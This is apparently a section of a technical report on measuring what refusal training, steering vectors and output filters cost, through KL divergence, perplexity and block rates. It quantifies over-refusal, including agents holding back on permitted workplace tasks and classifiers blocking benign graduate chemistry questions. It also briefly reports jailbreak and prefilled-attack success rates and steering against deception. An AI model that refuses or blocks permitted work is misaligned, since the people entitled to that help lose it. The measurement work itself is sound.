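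A high refusal rate can mean that a model is cautious about dangerous requests or that it refuses indiscriminately. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on biology prompts. It subtracts each model's refusal rate on benign prompts from its rate on dual-use prompts, which could serve either research or harm. A model that refuses 60% of each gets a score of zero.

An agent may over-refuse by stopping before an action instead of declining to answer. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) gave models workplace scenarios where they had to either proceed or hold back. The models held back in 28.1% of cases where they should have proceeded, and proceeded in 1.0% of cases where they should have held back. KL measured at the start of an answer could miss these decisions because they may come late in a task.

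### Partial help

Some models give part of the requested help instead of refusing outright. *BioTIER* (2026) tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts and counted a substantive answer as a non-refusal, even if it was incomplete or full of warnings. It counted an answer that offered only generic information as a refusal. A model could therefore leave out half of every answer without raising its refusal rate. RefusalBench counts partial compliance separately.

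KL increases when partial answers become more common, but it doesn't measure how much help is missing. Suppose partial answers rise from 1% to 5% of responses and nothing else changes. The reverse KL is 0.041 nats, the same as for an equal rise in refusals, although users who get partial answers still get some of what they asked for. If the model leaves out a detail near the end of a response, the divergence appears there rather than at the opening.

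Testers therefore need three categories (refusal, partial answer and full answer) and someone to read a sample of the partial ones.

### Training on the model's own answers

ThinkSafe trains a model on its own answers to benign and harmful prompts, keeping only those that pass a safety filter. For harmful prompts, the original model is first instructed to refuse, then writes its reasoning and refusal.

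The mathematics separates a necessary part of the divergence from an avoidable part. Let α be the share of the original model's answers to a prompt that the filter accepts. For any set of training answers that pass the filter:

KL(training answers ‖ original model) = −ln α + KL(training answers ‖ original model's accepted answers)

The first term is the minimum divergence needed to exclude unsafe answers. If the filter accepts 99% of the answers to a benign prompt, this term is only 0.01 nats per answer. The second term is zero when the training answers are the model's own answers that passed the filter. Answers from another model add to it on both benign and harmful prompts, whereas ThinkSafe adds to it only on harmful ones, where the instruction to refuse changes what the model writes. *ThinkSafe* weights the two kinds of prompt by their share of the training data and derives a condition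 under which its method has a lower total than training on another model's answers. The result applies to the training answers, so the trained model may diverge by a different amount.

In ThinkSafe's own tests, the method made Qwen3-4B much safer with no loss in average reasoning:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Harmful answers, average of three tests | XSTest refusals | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
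| None | 29.8% | 0.8% | 74.5 |
| Immediate refusals | 24.2% | 32.0% | 74.3 |
| SafeChain | 41.5% | 2.0% | 73.9 |
| STAR-1 | 24.9% | 6.8% | 74.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 5.8% | 2.8% | 77.2 |

Training on immediate refusals barely changed the reasoning score, even though refusals of safe prompts rose fortyfold. On the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the same training lowered the reasoning score from 45.0 to 40.6 and raised XSTest refusals to 83.6%. With ThinkSafe, the figures were 44.0 and 6.4%.

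Liu and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested ThinkSafe. The average reasoning score fell by 2.5 points on Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6 on Qwen3-4B and 1.9 on the DeepSeek model. Their tests included coding, which ThinkSafe's did not. Self-generated answers probably reduce the loss of reasoning, but they don't reliably prevent it.

Directly penalising divergence on benign prompts seems to help further. In one variant, ThinkSafe trained Qwen3-0.6B to minimise forward KL from the original model on benign prompts. The average reasoning score rose from 44.0 to 45.5, slightly above the original model's, and the combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusals fell from 29.7% to 26.4%.

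### Perplexity of safety answers

Perplexity under the original model is a quick way to check whether safety answers resemble what the model would write anyway. For Qwen3-1.7B, ThinkSafe's training answers had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1's. But the model trained on STAR-1's answers scored slightly higher on reasoning, at 65.0 compared with 64.4 for the one trained on ThinkSafe's.

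Zhang and colleagues asked whether this kind of perplexity could predict how well safety training lasts. They trained three pretrained models on 9,000 benign instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying the style of the answers to the harmful ones. They then trained the models on another 10,000 benign instructions and measured how much more harmful the models' answers became. The predictor was the perplexity of each safety-trained model's answers to harmful requests, computed with the original pretrained model.

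Lower perplexity went with better retention. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within each combination of model and safety dataset, but only 0.28 overall, so perplexity accounted for about 8% of the overall variation. The relationship also flattened below a perplexity of 3. The researchers say that the variety, length and content of the answers matter too, and that perplexity doesn't itself cause the forgetting. They recommend it as a "lightweight screening metric" for comparing styles of safety answer, followed by direct safety tests.

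Their results for Llama-3-8B show why the direct tests are necessary:

| Safety answers used in training | Perplexity | Harmful answers after safety training | Harmful answers after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusals | 38.4 | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| An assistant model's usual answers | 6.5 | 37.7% | 68.7% |
| Explanations of why the request is harmful | 3.6 | 35.1% | 60.6% |
| Stock refusals after a harmful opening | 3.6 | 77.4% | 82.0% |

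In the first three rows, lower perplexity goes with safer answers at both stages. The last row has the same perplexity as the explanations, but that model was unsafe from the start. Its harmful answers increased by less than five percentage points, mainly because they were already so common. Its perplexity may have been low because most of its answers complied with the request, as the original model's would have.

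## Measuring steering vectors

A steered model's divergence from its reference depends on the strength of the steering vector, which developers can change at any time. Doubling a small strength roughly quadruples KL, and at larger strengths KL can grow much faster. A single KL value is enough to describe a refusal-trained model on a given set of prompts, because its weights are fixed, but testers need to report a curve over strengths for a steering vector.

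### How a steering vector is made and applied

Most steering vectors are mean differences of the kind that the first section described. For *Steering Without Side Effects*, the researchers took requests for bad behaviour, such as how to hotwire a car, and paired each with a refusal and a compliant answer. They ran these texts through Llama-2-7b-chat and recorded the hidden state at the last token. At each layer, the vector is:

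v = (mean hidden state for the refusals) − (mean hidden state for the compliant answers)

The researchers then added k·v, where k is the strength, to the hidden state at every token position in layers 2 to 22. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses the same mean difference.

Averaging over many pairs helps cancel features unrelated to the behaviour. In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 70B at a strength of 2 with vectors made from different numbers of pairs. Vectors made from a single pair lowered its MMLU score by 60% on average, compared with 7.4% for vectors made from 55 pairs.

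Steering strengths are hard to compare between models because hidden states differ in length. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker steered, the typical length of a hidden state was about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and about 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. They define strength as a fraction of this length, but still needed strengths ten times smaller in Gemma to get a similar KL. Plotting a vector's effect against KL therefore makes models easier to compare than plotting it against strength.

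### How KL grows with strength

The quadrupling follows because KL is about half the variance of the logit shifts when the shifts are small, as shown in the section on flip rates. Sadeghi and Becker's results for Gemma fit this rule, since increasing the strength tenfold made KL about 100 times larger.

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to vectors added just before the model computes its logits. They point out that two vectors of equal length can change the probabilities by very different amounts. The variance is weighted by the reference's probabilities, so changing a likely token's logit produces a larger KL than changing an unlikely token's logit by the same amount. Adding 0.1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.7 gives a KL of about 0.001 nats, while doing the same to a token with probability 0.001 gives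 about 0.000005. Raising every logit equally gives a KL of zero, because the probabilities stay the same.

The rule holds only for small strengths, and it can fail on a benign prompt that the reference model rarely refuses. Suppose the reference model starts its answer with "Sorry" 0.1% of the time, and each unit of strength adds 1 to that token's logit and leaves the others unchanged.

| Strength | Chance of "Sorry" | Forward KL (nats) | KL predicted from strength 1 by the square rule |
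|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| 2 | 0.73% | 0.0044 | 0.0029 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.048 | 0.011 |
| 8 | 75% | 1.37 | 0.046 |

At strength 8 the model refuses three quarters of the time, and KL is 30 times the prediction. Measuring only at strength 1 would not have revealed this, so the curve should cover every strength developers might use.

*Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) derives an upper limit on forward KL:

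KL ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼Laγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

Here γ is the strength, a is how far the logits move per unit of strength, and L limits how much the later layers can make that response deviate from linear. The paper solves for the largest strength that keeps KL below a chosen value. This strength is safe but can be much lower than necessary. In the "Sorry" example, where a is 1 and L is 0, the upper bound on KL at strength 1 is 0.25 nats, about 350 times the true KL. Measuring KL at several strengths takes little work and gives a much better answer.

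The benefit of steering also needs to be reported as a curve over steering strengths. *Signatures of Steerability* summarises it as the slope of a line fitted to the behaviour at a range of strengths. That works while the relationship is roughly linear, but Hao and colleagues found that the benefit can fall at higher strengths. In Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that matched the target behaviour rose up to a strength of about 2 and then fell, as the model began to produce gibberish. In the 70B model, it rose up to a strength of about 6.

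KL per token can miss some side effects of steering entirely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) plots cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity), the size of the change in activations, and answer length at each steering strength. When the researchers steered a model towards compassion with one method, its answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at strengths of 4 and above. They computed the other measurements on only the first 50 tokens, so answer length had to be plotted separately.

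### Early practice: perplexity on chosen text

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which makes a vector from a single pair of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". In their main test of side effects, they steered GPT-2-XL towards the topic of weddings. They compared the model's perplexity with and without the vector on each sentence of 300,000 web documents, half of which contained words such as "bride" or "marriage". Perplexity fell on sentences about weddings and stayed about the same on unrelated ones. The tokens that gained the most probability were mostly wedding words. The vector also barely changed the model's predictions on a set of factual questions.

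They ran these tests at a strength of 1, which was enough to make more than 90% of outputs mention weddings when they steered at the best layer. For other vectors they usually searched strengths from 3 to 20, which could have much larger side effects.

The result also depends on the choice of text. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so steering that makes some texts more likely must make others less likely. Hao and colleagues describe another of Turner's experiments, in which a vector made from the word "worst" lowered perplexity on negative Yelp reviews and raised it on positive ones. An average over both kinds of review might have shown no change. When Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B towards French and compared random texts, a French text gained the most probability and a Dutch one lost the most.

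For a test closer to real use, they scored the unsteered model's own answers with the steered model. Perplexity rose on almost all topics at a strength of 1, and they concluded that even weak steering harms performance. But the average rise in log perplexity on answers sampled from the reference model estimates forward KL, which is never negative. We would therefore expect any change to the model, even an improvement, to raise perplexity on these answers, so only the size of the rise is informative.

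Turner and colleagues also measured the perplexity of steered text under an outside model. Steering Llama 3 8B away from toxic language raised perplexity only from 6.3 to 6.7. Steering the same model to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone raised it from 6.1 to 15.2. Part of that larger rise may come from the change in tone rather than from worse writing, because a positive ending to a negative review is surprising even when it is well written.

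### Dividing the effect by perplexity

Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, combined benefit and cost in one score, the perplexity-normalized effect size. At each strength α, they compute:

normalized effect = [p(α) − p(0)] / [PPL(α) / PPL(0)]

p(α) is the probability that the steered model's answer shows the target concept, such as humour or truthfulness, according to a classifier. PPL(α) is the steered model's perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations. The final score is the highest normalized effect minus the lowest, over all positive and negative strengths. To reduce noise, they fit a smooth curve in which the effect levels off and log perplexity grows with the square of the strength. This is the same growth as the square rule for KL, to which log perplexity is closely related.

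Dividing by relative perplexity assumes a fixed trade-off between changing more answers and raising perplexity. A vector that changes 40% of answers without affecting perplexity scores 0.40, and so does one that changes 80% of answers and doubles perplexity. Developers who need fluent text would prefer the first. The score also counts steering in both directions, although a developer who wants fewer harmful answers will only steer in one.

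Small divergences hardly affect the score. The logarithm of PPL(α)/PPL(0) is roughly the KL per token, so dividing the effect by this ratio roughly multiplies it by e^(−KL). A KL of 0.01 nats per token lowers the score by only 1%. In the previous section's example, where refusals of benign prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the penalty would be less than a hundredth of a percent.

The paper also tests a vector for "appropriateness", defined as complying with harmless requests and refusing toxic ones. Steering with it made the models more likely to comply with everything or to refuse everything, depending on the sign. No vector scored above 0.41 on appropriateness, but when compliance was the target, the best score was 1.00, the highest for any concept. A vector that makes a model refuse indiscriminately can therefore score very well, because the refusals count as the effect and fixed conversations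 reveal little of the harm.

### Comparing directions at the same strength

Recent work shows more clearly how much steering directions differ. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) steered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in scenarios that tempted it to deceive, such as being asked about a factory accident that would bring heavy fines if reported. Some vectors came from examples where the model had been told to deceive, and others from examples where it deceived without being told to. Luikham took the activations from either the last token of the prompt or the response, and applied the vectors at layers 19 to 32.

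The table shows the vectors meant to stop the model from leaving out relevant facts. Without steering, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 4.81, and a judge model gave the answers an average omission score of 49.7 out of 100.

| Source of the vector | Perplexity at strength 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Omission score at strength 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed, prompt | 5.25 | 7.32 | 13.44 | 25.6 | 17.4 | 14.2 |
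| Instructed, response | 6.95 | 13.95 | 63.55 | 31.8 | 26.3 | 61.1 |
| Uninstructed, prompt | 5.64 | 8.54 | 17.92 | 25.8 | 14.0 | 23.3 |
| Uninstructed, response | 7.95 | 64.51 | 1,313 | 37.4 | 55.2 | 75.4 |
| Six random vectors | 4.86–4.90 | 5.12–5.21 | 5.67–5.85 | 47.4–55.1 | 44.7–59.9 | 40.2–63.8 |

At strength 1.5, two of the vectors for suppressing fabrication also raised perplexity, to 276 and 401. For three of the four vectors in the table, the benefit shrank or reversed at the highest strength, while the cost kept rising. A developer who looked only at strength 1.5 would choose the "instructed, prompt" vector over the "uninstructed, prompt" one, but the latter had the lowest omission score of all at strength 1.0.

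These figures roughly follow the square rule. Across Luikham's 16 combinations of vector and sign, doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1.0 multiplied the rise in log perplexity by a median of 4.5. The factor ranged from 2.9 to 10.

Random vectors barely changed perplexity, so they are a weak control at equal strength. They might fail to change the model's honesty only because they disturb the model so little. It would be fairer to raise the random vector's strength until it disturbs the model as much as the real one does.

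### Comparing directions at the same KL

To make that comparison, Sadeghi and Becker steered three models and measured forward KL at the next token after each of 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. For each model and concept, they used the KL that the mean-difference vector produced at a modest strength as the budget for every other direction. The budgets for truthfulness and sentiment ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats.

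They ran each direction at six strengths, none of which was likely to match the budget exactly. To estimate the effect at the budget, they interpolated in the square root of KL between the two nearest strengths. Suppose a direction has a KL of 0.0005 nats and an effect of 0.2 at one strength, and a KL of 0.008 nats and an effect of 0.8 at four times that strength. For a budget of 0.002 nats, interpolating in KL gives an effect of 0.32, while interpolating in its square root gives 0.40. A KL of 0.002 nats corresponds to twice the lower strength, so 0.40 is correct if the effect is proportional to strength.

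At the same KL budget, the directions that best detected whether a statement was true produced only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. Because the budgets were equal, gentler steering could not explain the gap. The ranking also held up fairly well when the researchers compared the directions at budgets from a quarter to four times the original, which suggests that the exact choice of budget was not critical.

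They also steered the models towards answering "I don't know". Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, this raised the share of abstentions by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same KL raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. But the real vector also raised abstentions by 7, 3 and 1 points among questions that the models had previously answered correctly. Users lose those correct answers, and KL on neutral sentences couldn't have shown how many.

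Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that the budget covers only the next token after neutral sentences, not the task prompts or the text the models generate. None of those 200 positions is the start of an answer, where a refusal would appear. The budgets are also close to the noise that Yang and colleagues found between two runs of identical weights. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering for harmless purposes can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, which an average over neutral or benign text doesn't reveal.

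Some researchers try to exclude the intended effect of steering from the measurement. *FishBack* (2026) defines an off-target KL, which drops the tokens related to the steered concept, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and compares the results before and after steering. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) also uses off-target KL, and finds that its "dual" steering method changes the distribution over unrelated tokens less than adding a vector does.

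Off-target KL suits a vector that changes the topic or language of a text, but not one that promotes refusals. On a benign prompt, a higher probability of "Sorry" is itself the unwanted effect, and rescaling the other tokens' probabilities can hide it completely, as it did in the earlier example of keeping only the top tokens.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

*Steering Without Side Effects* uses KL as a training target. The loss in its method, KL-then-steer, is:

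average over steering vectors v of KL(model in training with v ‖ original model without v)

With the original model as the reference, this is reverse KL, which is more sensitive to added refusals than forward KL. The researchers trained Llama-2-7b-chat on 200,000 benign conversations. For each batch, they made a new vector by contrasting sentences about a bad concept, such as crime, with sentences about harmless ones, such as tennis. They applied the vector at a random strength in either direction. They left one batch in eight unsteered to help preserve the model's normal behaviour.

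They then steered the trained model towards harmlessness and tested it with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. They also used a stronger attack that writes the start of a harmful answer for the model. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10. Some versions also had preference training (DPO), which teaches a model to favour good answers over bad ones.

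| Model | Steering strength | Successful jailbreaks | Successful prefilled attacks | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-then-steer | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Preference training only | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
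| KL-then-steer and preference training | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

The paper's main result is a 44% cut in successful jailbreaks with a 1.5% drop on MT-Bench, but no version in its tables achieved both. The 1.5% drop matches KL-then-steer alone at strength 0.5, which cut successful jailbreaks by 13%. The paper credits the 44% to combining KL-then-steer with preference training, but the combined version in the table cut successful jailbreaks by about a third and lowered MT-Bench by 3.5%. Preference training without steering produced most of that effect.

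KL-then-steer still reduced how much steering lowered MT-Bench scores. At strength 0.5, steering lowered the original model's score by 0.48 points and the trained model's by 0.20. The benefit also extended to steering against sycophancy, which the training hadn't targeted. Sycophancy here means choosing whatever answer the user suggests. At strength 1, the original model's rate of choosing the suggested answer fell from 71% to 41%, and the trained model's fell from 68% to 35%, with a slightly higher MT-Bench score. The training didn't eliminate the loss from steering, though. At strength 0.75 in the harmlessness test, the trained model lost 1.46 points.

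Developers can also limit the side effects of steering by applying it only to prompts that a classifier flags as suspicious. KL is then zero on every benign prompt that the classifier doesn't flag. Llama Guard 2 flagged none of the MT-Bench questions, so steering the original model this way left its score at 6.53. But the classifier also missed many attacks, and successful jailbreaks fell only from 20.3% to 20.0%.

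These results are good evidence that KL on benign prompts is a useful training target. They are much weaker evidence that KL is a good measure of cost, because the researchers judged their models by attack rates and MT-Bench and did not test whether the remaining KL predicted the remaining loss of helpfulness. A vector with half the KL of another might do half as much damage, or nearly the same amount.

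Training on KL also makes a low KL less informative afterwards. The researchers explain that steering still works on jailbreaks because jailbreaks look different from the benign conversations used in training. Benign requests that look different from those conversations, such as specialist questions or harmless questions about dangerous topics, may also still be fully sensitive to steering. Measuring KL on ordinary conversations would miss this, so a model trained this way needs testing on other kinds of benign prompts.

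## Measuring output filters

An output filter leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, so a tester can work out the divergence it causes by hand from how often it blocks answers and what users get instead. If a filter blocks 0.38% of answers, reverse KL is 0.0038 nats per answer when the software draws another answer, but it can be 0.093 nats when the software shows a fixed message. Users lose the same answers either way, so KL is a poor measure of a filter's cost.

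### Drawing another answer

Suppose the software samples answers from the reference model until one passes the filter. Let α be the acceptance rate, which is the share of the reference's answers to a prompt that pass. With p for the reference and q for the filtered system:

q(y) = p(y)/α if answer y passes, and 0 if the filter blocks it

Dividing by α makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. Every answer that users can still receive is 1/α times as likely as before, so ln(q/p) equals −ln α for all of them. Reverse KL is the average of that logarithm over the filtered system's answers:

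reverse KL = −ln α

A blocking rate of 0.38% means the acceptance rate α is 0.9962, which gives a divergence of 0.0038 nats. The software needs 1/α draws on average, or 1.004 here, so α also determines the extra computation.

Forward KL is infinite because it averages ln(p/q) over the reference's answers, and q is zero for any answer that the filter blocks. A small sample can miss this. If a tester draws 100 answers from the reference, there is a 68% chance that the filter blocks none of them, which gives an estimate of −0.0038 nats. The estimate would be infinite if the sample contained even one blocked answer.

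Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, prove that −ln α is the smallest reverse KL any fully compliant system can have. Let r be any distribution that gives blocked answers a probability of zero. For each answer that r can produce, r/p equals r/q times q/p, and q/p is always 1/α. Taking logarithms and averaging over r gives:

KL(r ‖ p) = KL(r ‖ q) − ln α

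The first term on the right is never negative and is zero only when r equals q. *ThinkSafe* applied this identity to its training answers.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example with five possible answers, whose probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are valid. Resampling raises their probabilities to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, which gives a reverse KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A system that always gave the first answer would also comply fully, but its reverse KL would be 2.30 nats.

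Resampling has the lowest reverse KL because it preserves the relative odds of the allowed answers. Kim and colleagues imagine a model that is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa. If both sentences pass the filter, the ratio stays at 100. Other ways of enforcing a rule can change such ratios. If software banned the word "malaria" by removing it from the list of possible next tokens, the model would still write "Mosquitoes raise the risk of" as often as before, but would then have to name something else. Resampling would discard every answer that contained the word, so such openings would become rarer.

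### Showing a fixed message

More often, a fixed message replaces the blocked answer. Let b be the blocking rate, 1 − α, and let ε be the probability that the reference would write exactly that message by itself. Other answers that pass keep their old probabilities and add nothing to reverse KL. Only the message becomes more likely, rising from ε to b + ε:

reverse KL = (b + ε) · ln((b + ε)/ε) ≈ b · (ln b − ln ε)

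The approximation holds when ε is much smaller than b. For b = 0.0038 and ε = e^−30 (about one in ten trillion), it gives 0.0038 × (30 − 5.57), or 0.093 nats, which is 24 times the figure for resampling.

| Replacement for the blocked 0.38% | Reverse KL (nats per answer) |
|---|---|
| Another answer from the reference | 0.0038 |
| Message with probability e^−10 | 0.017 |
| Message with probability e^−15 | 0.036 |
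| Message with probability e^−30 | 0.093 |
| Message with probability e^−60 | 0.207 |
| Error code that the model can never write | Infinite |

The 30-token refusal in the section on computing perplexity had a probability of about e^−15. Adding a link to a help page could easily make such a message far less likely. A developer could also cut the divergence from 0.093 to 0.036 nats by switching to the model's usual refusal, without unblocking any answers.

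Some products send the blocked request to another model. Suppose the replacement answers are 400 tokens long and diverge from the reference by 0.25 nats per token, or 100 nats per answer. Reverse KL is then about 0.0038 × (100 − 5.57), or 0.36 nats. This is almost four times the reverse KL for a fixed message that doesn't help the user at all.

Total variation doesn't depend on the wording. With either resampling or a fixed message, a share b of the probability moves from blocked answers to allowed ones, so total variation equals the blocking rate, exactly 0.0038. The tester might as well report the blocking rate.

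### When the filter blocks every answer to a prompt

The calculations so far use the same blocking rate for every prompt, but real filters block most answers to a few prompts and almost none to the rest. The table shows four ways a filter can block 0.38% of all answers. The fixed message has probability e^−30 on every prompt.

| Answers lost | Average reverse KL, resampling | Average reverse KL, fixed message |
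|---|---|---|
| 0.38% of answers to every prompt | 0.0038 | 0.093 |
| 50% of answers to 0.76% of prompts | 0.0053 | 0.111 |
| 99% of answers to 0.384% of prompts | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| All answers to 0.38% of prompts | Infinite | 0.114 |

In the last row, the acceptance rate for the blocked prompts is zero, so its logarithm is infinite and resampling would never finish. One such prompt makes the average infinite, no matter how many other prompts the filter does not affect.

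This is the normal case for any filter that screens prompts, because it rejects the prompt whatever the model would have answered. Leaving those prompts out of the average would exclude exactly the users who lost something and give a reverse KL of zero. Putting the overall acceptance rate into the formula gives only a minimum (0.0038 nats in every row), as it did with refusal rates. A tester should report the share of prompts that the filter blocks completely. Any average divergence should cover only the other prompts.

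### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Published figures for real filters are mostly blocking rates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to defend against jailbreaks. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had language models generate training examples from it. They used these examples to train one classifier for prompts and another for answers. The answer classifier updates its harm score after every token, and the software stops the answer if the score passes a threshold, so a false alarm can leave the user with an incomplete answer.

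Their prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused far less:

| Prompts | Sample | Extra refusals from the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai traffic | 5,000 random conversations from Free and Pro users | 0.38% |
| Chemistry questions in MMLU | Size not given | 1.50% |
| Chemistry conversations from WildChat | 1,000 conversations | 3.4% |
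| Chemistry questions in GPQA | Size not given | 26.05% |

MMLU's questions are at school and college level, GPQA's are at graduate level, and WildChat is a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The classifiers blocked GPQA chemistry questions nearly 70 times as often as ordinary traffic. These rates are compatible. If graduate-level chemistry made up 1% of traffic and the classifiers blocked 26.05% of it, blocking 0.12% of everything else would bring the overall rate to 0.38%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the errors on difficult chemistry to the classifiers' limited knowledge. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors while blocking the same share of attacks.

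The 0.38% traffic figure rests on only about 19 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the paper, describes the rise as not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. If the researchers scored the same answers with and without the classifiers, the classifiers could only add refusals, and 19 in 5,000 is consistent with a true rate of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. Some of these refusals could be correct, since random traffic may include harmful requests.

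The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find chemistry conversations in WildChat, then drew 500 with a single user message and 500 with several. The guarded model itself refused 3.6% of the 1,000, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%. Only that 3.4% counts towards the filter's cost. The researchers had also used WildChat to set the classifiers' thresholds, so the block rate on new chemistry conversations might be higher.

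False-positive rates also depend on what developers tolerate. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while adding no more than 0.5 percentage points of false positives on WildChat conversations with several messages. They allowed up to 5% on single-message conversations. The range of restricted subjects also affects the rate. Similar classifiers that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

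The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers estimated this from Anthropic's API prices and 1,000 prompts and answers from Claude.ai. The prompts averaged 19,323 tokens and the answers 607, so prompts made up about 97% of the text that the classifiers read. The overhead would be lower for someone who sends short prompts and gets long answers, because reading a token costs less than writing one. The estimate does not measure waiting time.

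### The January 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with a two-stage system. First, a linear probe, a very simple classifier, reads activations that the guarded model computes anyway. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on it. Between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, it flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

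Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, at a compute cost of about 1%. The 87% comes from comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, which came from a small sample of traffic to a different model. Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate for their own implementation of the earlier design:

| System | Production traffic refused | Compute relative to the earlier design |
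|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system's refusal rate was about a third lower than 0.073%. Two of the intermediate systems refused even less often, but they were easier to attack and used far more compute. These comparisons are rough because the systems guarded different models. The saving in compute is much larger than the uncertainty about refusals.

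The 0.05% average may not reflect scientists' experience. When Cunningham and colleagues set a probe and two ordinary classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. The final system gives slightly more weight to the probe's score than to the classifier's. A fall in the average is therefore weak evidence that the 26% rate on graduate chemistry fell in proportion.

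### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic accepted a much higher false-positive rate for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model for other uses while it improved the classifier. As a safety margin, the filter also blocks requests that are very likely benign. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

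In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's tests. Readers can't turn that percentage into a false-positive rate without knowing how common fallbacks had been and how many were mistaken. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. In the system card for its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic again gives relative comparisons, reporting fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but safeguards that are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

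The effect of a block depends on the product. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the Claude apps normally rerun the request on an Opus model and display a notice. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect many later answers. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. API developers get only a stop reason, a code showing why the answer ended, unless they have set up a fallback. The classifiers also check files and search results, so they can block a request because of text the user didn't write. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests, including those that the biology classifier stops before any output.

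Vals AI's benchmark results show how much the replacement can matter. As DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports, the company sent requests that Fable 5 refused to Claude Opus 4.8, and then calculated what the scores would be if each refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | Refusals sent to Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, an overall score | 75.14% | 74.92% |
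| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The filter blocked the same questions in both columns. The fallback recovered more than 37 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, but the overall index barely changed.

A fallback helps less when the second model is much weaker at the task. On cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with its classifiers performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while the same underlying model without them was far ahead on skills such as exploit development. Much of that loss is intended, but a defender whose legitimate request triggers the classifiers also gets Opus 4.8's level of help.

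### Which numbers to report

Four measurements describe a filter's cost better than KL does:

| Measurement | How to get it |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate for each group of users | Run the filter on benign prompts from each group, and count blocks only where the unfiltered model would have helped. Give the number of prompts. |
| Delay | Time the first token and the complete answer with the filter on and off. Time blocked requests separately, including any second attempt. |
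| Compute | Measure the extra cost per request at each group's usual prompt and answer lengths. |
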